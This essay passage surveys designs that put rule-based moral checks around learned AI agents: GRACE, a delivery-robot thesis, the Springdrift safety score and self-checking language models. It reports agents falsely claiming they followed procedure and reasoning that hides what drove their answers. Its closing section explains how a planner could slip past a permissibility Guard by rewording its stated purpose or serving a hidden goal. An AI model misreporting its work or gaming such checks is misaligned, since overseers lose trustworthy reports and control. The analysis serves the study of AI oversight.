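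In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

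Those models are old, but more recent evidence isn't reassuring either. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run in HANDBOOK.md, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. The model that never opened the laboratory results reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". They regard the agent's own report as the least reliable part of a run's record.

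The reasoning written during a run was more useful than the report at the end. It showed that GPT-5.5 knew it had no authorization, and the exact step at which Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the analyst for the controller. A permissibility check could reasonably stop an action because of such reasoning, since an agent rarely has a motive to incriminate itself falsely, but the reasoning should carry much less weight as grounds for allowing an action. For example, if the robot writes that it is going in to help the occupant, that shouldn't be enough to open the door.

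Even this limited use may become less dependable. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an observer is less able to detect what the model is doing, including misbehaviour, from its written reasoning.

### Rules and learning behind the wheel

Researchers have compared hand-written and learned decision-makers on the same driving tasks. The nuPlan benchmark uses recorded traffic from real cities and scores a planner from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. It supplies the map and the positions of other road users, so it tests how a planner chooses actions, not how it forms beliefs from camera images. Every planner also has the same goal, to follow its route, so the scores don't reflect differences in goals.

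In 2023 a mostly rule-based planner did best. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, introduced PDM-Closed, which considers 15 ways of following the lane by combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each for a few seconds, scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and chooses the best. Part of its advantage comes from the resemblance between its internal scoring and the benchmark's.

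The same work shows a risk of learning by imitation. A small network called PDM-Open was very good at predicting the path a human driver had taken, scoring 86, but it scored only about 50 when it had to drive. Small errors put the car in positions the human drivers had never been in, and the network hadn't learned to recover from them.

By 2025 learned planners had nearly caught up. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Diffusion Planner, which also learns from human driving but generates whole trajectories for its own car and the cars nearby. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that learns by trial and error in simulation. It is rewarded for completing the route, and an infraction reduces the reward or ends the run. This policy is about as flattened as a policy can be, because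 the traffic rules exist only as these penalties.

| Planner | How it decides | Other cars replay a recording | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | hand-written rules | 93 | 92 |
| Diffusion Planner (2025) | learned from human driving | 90 | 83 |
| Diffusion Planner with a rule-based step | learned, then adjusted and scored by rules | 94 | 93 |
| CaRL (2025) | learned by trial and error | 91 | 91 |

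The top planners' scores differ only slightly, but the gaps are larger on a set of harder scenarios. There, PDM-Closed fell to 65 with recorded traffic and 75 with reactive traffic, while the Diffusion Planner scored 76 and 69 on its own, and 79 and 82 with the rule-based step. PDM-Closed probably dropped partly because its rules allow only a few manoeuvres. It never moves more than a metre from the centre of its lane, so it can only wait behind a lorry parked there.

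## Learned components inside a design with a separate check

Like the hybrid driving planner, GRACE combines a learned component with explicit rules, which in this case are moral ones. Jahn and colleagues intend it to wrap around agents of almost any design, including language models that nobody can inspect. An agent in GRACE reaches a decision in three stages:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Phi_{\text{perm}} &= \text{MM}(o_t)\\
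a_{\text{prop}} &= \text{DMM}(\Phi_{\text{perm}},\,o_t)\\
a_t &= \text{Guard}(a_{\text{prop}},\,\Phi_{\text{perm}},\,o_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The Moral Module (MM) derives the permitted types of action, $\Phi_{\text{perm}}$, from the agent's latest observation, $o_t$. The Decision-Making Module (DMM), which contains the original agent, then proposes an action that serves its goal. The Guard compares this proposal with the permitted types and either lets it through or sends it back. Each module has its own memory, which this version of the equations omits. Only the MM has to reason with explicit rules.

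The Moral Advisor is separate from the agent and may be a person, a committee or another system. It gives feedback only when the agent has done something wrong, naming the type of action it expected and the reason for it.

GRACE as written uses belief and intended action but not the goal. The Moral Module works from what the agent observes, the Guard tests the action, and none of the three equations includes the agent's purpose. Like other governors that don't receive the planner's purpose, GRACE could apply the original bedroom rule but not the version that allows entry only to help.

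### Two messages from a patient

The therapy assistant's rule about the patient's wishes ranks above its rule about privacy. But when the patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself, only the privacy rule applies, so the assistant does nothing.

The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module then finds that the fault lies in the rules, not in the planner or the Guard, because reporting was not among the permitted types. It adds a rule that the assistant should report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case, which was only the privacy rule.

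In the next case, the patient announces the same plan and asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules now apply. Reporting would reveal where he is, but the reporting rule outranks the privacy rule. Reporting would also go against his wish, and neither the reporting rule nor the rule about respecting his wishes outranks the other, so the Moral Module permits the assistant to report or not. The Decision-Making Module proposes to call for help, and the Guard can reject the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

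The conflict remains open partly by chance. If the first message had also asked the assistant not to mention the patient's brother, the rule about wishes would have applied in the criticised case, and the module would have ranked reporting above it. The second message would then have led directly to a report because of an earlier request unrelated to reporting. It would be safer to rank the new rule only above the rules that blocked it.

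GRACE also drops the privacy rule while the patient still needs it. In its default logic, a rule is dropped when a higher-ranked rule that applies contradicts it, even if the agent doesn't end up following the higher-ranked one. For the second message, Jahn and colleagues therefore list only reporting the risk and following the patient's wish as permitted types, with no mention of privacy. An assistant that stayed silent about the risk could pass his location to an advertiser, and the Guard would check only whether it had done as he asked.

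The Guard's test has a related weakness, because an action passes if it falls under *at least one* permitted type. This works when the agent can do only one of two things. But if the assistant must both protect a location and avoid the subject of the brother, a message that protects the location but brings up the brother would pass, unless the Moral Module has combined the two duties into one type.

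### Who decides between reporting and silence

Whether to report or stay silent is probably one of the most serious decisions the assistant will make, and GRACE leaves it to the module that pursues the agent's goal. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because a neural network can estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed, which a short list of rules can't do.

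Those estimates directly affect what the assistant ought to do, so part of the moral reasoning has moved back into the learned policy. The same module may also have learned that patients stop using the service after someone reports them, and nothing in the three equations prevents it from taking that into account. The separation still excludes any option that neither rule supports, but it excludes very little in this case because doing nothing counts as following the patient's wish.

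The Moral Advisor's feedback won't necessarily settle which rule takes priority. If the Advisor thinks reporting is right, and the assistant reports because this happens to suit its therapeutic goal, the Advisor sees no violation and gives no feedback. The two rules stay unranked, and the assistant may keep silent next time. GRACE would work better if it sent every unresolved conflict to the Advisor, including those that ended well.

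That does not resolve the first such conflict, when there may be no time to ask. A designer could limit the learned module to estimating the chance of serious harm and the chance that a call would prevent it. The Moral Module would then compare those numbers with cut-offs that the staff had chosen. The staff would have to defend the cut-offs, but the patient's value as a customer would not affect the decision. This seems enough to preserve the separation, provided that engineers train the learned module on what happened to patients and not on the success of the therapy business.

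None of this has been tested quantitatively yet. Jahn and colleagues plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably agents follow the norms, and how well the system incorporates advice from real overseers. They also cite a version for language models, which Lisa Dargasz released as software in January 2026, but they give no results for it.

### A delivery robot on a bridge

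Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, does report results for an earlier version of the design that *Acting for the Right Reasons* had proposed in 2024. In its simulation, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot can knock people off it by bumping into them, and someone walking along the shore may fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out.

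The robot has three trained networks, one for delivering, one for rescuing, and one for predicting which moves would push someone off the bridge. A symbolic module decides which of them is in control. If the robot has a duty to rescue, the rescue network chooses every move. Otherwise the delivery network chooses, and the third network blocks any move it rates as too dangerous. The robot learned both duties, and to put rescue first, from an automatic judge's feedback.

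Dargasz compared this robot with one that had no symbolic module and learned from a single reward combining deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing people. Each test had 1,000 episodes. In the last two tests, every episode began with the duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone in.

| Robot | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
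|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Single reward | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Separate reasons, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Separate reasons, 30% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

The robot with separate reasons did what the judge had taught it. Its 44 pushes match the 44 episodes in which it detected a conflict between its duties. But the robot with a single reward pushed nobody and still rescued everyone. When someone was on the bridge, it waited one step for them to move and then reached the drowning person in time. It made more rescues because it also learned where people fall in and waited there, while the other robot had often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

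So the 44 pushes were probably avoidable. The architecture treats any move other than the one the rescue network selects as a failure to rescue. If the module had listed every move from which the robot could still arrive in time, waiting would have satisfied both duties. Dargasz defends the ranking on the ground that the judge doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in. That is a fair defence of the judge, but the robot trained in a world where it could have learned these things, as the other robot showed, and its symbolic module had no way to use them. The module would apply the same ranking even if a person could float for an hour and every collision were fatal.

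Another experiment shows that engineers can't always add a check to a finished planner. In a world with two bridges, a person always stood on one of them. The delivery network, trained without the check, learned to take that bridge because it was shorter. When Dargasz switched on the check, the robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. After training with the check on, it took the other bridge and completed all 1,000. She notes that Emery Neufeld and colleagues had run into the same problem with a reinforcement learner shielded by a "normative supervisor". A language model might do better because it can read why the Guard rejected a proposal, and GRACE allows the Moral Module to send its reasons along with the permitted action types.

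These experiments leave out one of the hardest parts of the task, working out the morally relevant facts. The simulation always gives the symbolic module correct information about whether someone is on the bridge or in the water.

### When the learner has no recorded purpose

A supervisor can also influence what an agent learns instead of blocking its moves. In Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning, as Alcaraz describes it, the simulated world labels each state the agent visits, for example as "speed above 50". The supervisor applies constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, to determine whether the labels amount to a violation, such as speeding. The agent receives that verdict and learns a policy that puts compliance ahead of its ordinary reward.

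Alcaraz's own pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, adds advisers that argue over whether a norm applies, each representing a different stakeholder. For example, one adviser might argue that the norm against speeding doesn't apply because the passenger is having a heart attack, while another might argue that it still applies because he has already reached the hospital. Since writing such arguments by hand is laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. He tested the learner in several versions of a simulated taxi world, tracking reward and violations during training, and compared the extraction algorithm with a standard classifier.

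The argument graph can show why a norm applied, but the learner has no record of why it acted, only estimates of how much reward and how many violations will follow from each action. For example, the robot on Dargasz's shore that waits at the dangerous spot may seem to be there to keep people safe, but its training rewarded rescues. A robot that aimed at safety would wait there too, but it would put up a fence if it could, while one that aimed at rescues would leave the gap open.

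Norm labels don't distinguish these robots, because neither has broken a norm by waiting. A recorded goal would distinguish them if that goal actually drove the planner. Dargasz's robot with separate reasons has at least a coarse record of this kind. An engineer can see that the rescue network is in control and that it took over because someone was in the water, but not why it went left instead of right or whether it favors outcomes in which more people fall in.

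### Language models inside fixed rules

A language model could supply a BDI agent's beliefs, goals or plans. It could turn a resident's words into the belief that she has consented, turn a nurse's request into a goal, or propose a plan when the plan library has none that fits. The permissibility check can stop a bad plan because it examines the plan itself. A misunderstood goal often leads to an action that is permitted but useless, though it could also satisfy a rule that depends on the agent's purpose. A false belief is the most dangerous mistake, because the check relies on beliefs without testing them.

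Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose a design of this sort for quality control in drug manufacturing. A formal model of the process determines the next step, much as a plan library would, and a language model carries it out. For instance, when a batch of raw material is contaminated, the language model reads the documents and classifies the problem as minor, major or critical. A critical problem requires a report to the regulator. The agent can't skip an approval or do the steps in the wrong order, whatever the documents contain. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents* is a research agenda, so it has no test results.

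A system that its developer has actually run is Springdrift, a long-lived assistant built on language models. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a safety check that combines a model's judgement with fixed rules. For each proposed action, there is a list of features, such as accurate sources or a professional tone, each with an importance from 0 to 5. A language model rates how far the action falls short on each feature, also from 0 to 5. The system multiplies the two numbers for each feature, adds the products, and divides by the highest possible total:

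$$D'=\frac{\sum_i \text{importance}_i\times\text{shortfall}_i}{25\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features. By default, an action that scores below 0.35 goes ahead. If the score is higher, fixed rules compare the relevant norms by rank, with ethics above law and law above etiquette. The output is a verdict and a list of the rules that produced it.

Brady tested the fixed rules on all 7,056 pairs of the 84 kinds of norm they can represent. The rules always gave an answer, and always the same one for the same pair. Making a norm stronger never weakened its standing. But in two thirds of the pairs, the rules could disregard a norm at once because it required something impossible or carried no weight. More importantly, the test began with norms already in the right form. As Brady acknowledges, it doesn't measure how safe the whole system is.

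One of his worked examples suggests that the whole system could fail because of the language model's ratings. An email that reveals internal information scores $64/125\approx0.51$, just above the limit of 0.50 at which the email agent must reject it. If the language model had rated one feature of importance 4 a single point lower, the score would have been $60/125=0.48$. That score would not have required rejection, and the email might only have needed changes.

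Averaging causes a worse problem. Brady's example of a report has eight features, including accurate sources (importance 5) and accurate causal claims (importance 4). If every source were invented and every causal claim wrong, but the report were otherwise faultless, the score would be

$$\frac{5\times5+4\times5}{200}=0.225$$

The report would go out without the fixed rules examining it. A designer could prevent this by having the rules examine any action with a severe fault in an important feature, whatever the action's average.

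During 23 days with a single operator, the check rejected 1,208 of 4,835 items and returned another 594 for changes. Brady attributes the high rate partly to settings he was still adjusting. These figures don't measure how often the check was right.

### Language models that judge permissibility themselves

The other approach drops the separate check and has the agent judge its own action before acting. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) insert the relevant rules into a language model's context at each step. The model must state its intended action, review the rules, reason about whether the action complies, and then decide to proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a person.

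The test used software that orders stock for supermarkets, with four scenarios and ten differently worded runs of each. The model was correct in all ten runs when handling a routine data request and when changing supplier during a disruption. It was correct in nine of the ten runs in each of the other two scenarios, where it had to refer a \$45,000 order to a manager or where a manipulated request directed it to an unapproved supplier. The extra reasoning took about 0.65 seconds per action.

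In both errors, the model was given the right rules and identified the problem, but reached the wrong conclusion. One of those rules required human approval for orders above \$10,000, which a program could have applied correctly by comparing two numbers. Bandara and colleagues also report that all 19 referrals to a person were justified, so there were no false alarms. But the model missed one of the 20 runs that called for a referral.

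They argue that governance inside the agent's reasoning is more robust than an external filter because the model can apply the intention behind a rule to cases its author didn't foresee. Their experiment doesn't establish this because it includes no external filter for comparison. A filter could have handled their example of the unapproved supplier by looking up the name in the list of approved suppliers. The argument is more convincing for a rule such as "treat residents with respect", which can't be applied by lookup.

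Bandara and colleagues accept that a model may give different verdicts on the same question, and they recommend adding fixed checks where that is unacceptable. It seems right for fixed code to handle amounts, names and dates, and for the language model to handle rules that need interpretation. The model's approval should never override a rejection by the code.

### Errors where the modules meet

Even if every module works as designed, the wrong information can pass between them. Suppose a therapy assistant like the one in GRACE receives 10,000 messages a week, and ten of them express a real intention of self-harm. A language model extracts the fact "harm is foreseeable" from nine of those ten, and wrongly from 1% of the others. The Moral Module will then receive about 109 warnings, of which 100 are false. Each one correctly triggers the duty to report, which correctly outranks privacy, and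 the assistant may reveal the whereabouts of 100 people who were joking or exaggerating. (These numbers are invented, but a rare danger will produce something like this unless the extraction is extremely accurate.)

The Moral Advisor's feedback changes the rules and their ranking, so it doesn't help much with misread messages. If the assistant misses a veiled threat, the feedback will be that it should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable, but the assistant already has that rule. It needs a component that reads messages more accurately, and the developers could use the Advisor's correction as an example to train it.

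Checking the format of an extracted fact doesn't catch such errors either. Rombach and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a severity rating that is correctly formatted but wrong. If it rates a dangerous contamination as minor, the rule about informing the regulator never applies. They suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers, calibrated to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set contains both "minor" and "critical", the process waits for a person. The 90% rate is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so an unfamiliar kind of contamination could still get a confident wrong answer.

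A system may also attribute a fact to the wrong source. Brady reports that questions from Springdrift's helper agents entered the channel for the operator's messages, so a helper could in effect impersonate the operator, whose messages the system examines less strictly than other input. The main agent described the fault after detecting odd patterns in its conversations, and Brady replaced the mechanism.

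Descriptions of actions are hard for the Guard to check, especially when the action is speech. A message that the patient is "where he always feeds the ducks" reveals his location to anyone who knows him, without naming the park. A second language model might detect this, but if it is a copy of the first, it will tend to miss the same things.

Dargasz found a subtler mismatch, in which different modules applied the same duty differently. Her judge took the duty not to push people to mean that the robot should stay off an occupied bridge. The robot's network had learned only to avoid actual pushes, so the robot walked onto the bridge behind people. The judge also expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it rescued whoever was nearest. The robot's symbolic reasoning matched the judge's in both cases, and its log would have shown no error. Engineers can find such mismatches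 only by comparing what the agent does with what the rule writers expected.

A planner that must submit its purpose may submit whichever purpose passes, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose the care robot's planner is a language model, and the Guard rejects "enter to collect the laundry" but allows "enter to check on the occupant". Training that rewards completed tasks will favour the second wording. Repeated attempts have a similar effect without any training. If the Guard wrongly accepts a forbidden entry for one wording in twenty, and the errors are independent, a planner that can try ten wordings gets through with a probability of $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The Guard should therefore keep a record that it has rejected the movement, and require new evidence about the occupant before it reconsiders.

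The check can also use the stated purpose to limit what the robot does next. If the robot enters to help the occupant, the check could allow only steps that help her, such as lifting her or calling a nurse, and forbid the robot to touch the laundry until it has left the room and asked again. A robot that states a false purpose might still get into the room, but it could do little there to further its real goal. This restriction fails when the permitted steps also serve the hidden goal, as they do for the robot that puts the occupant to bed so that its maker receives her sleep data.
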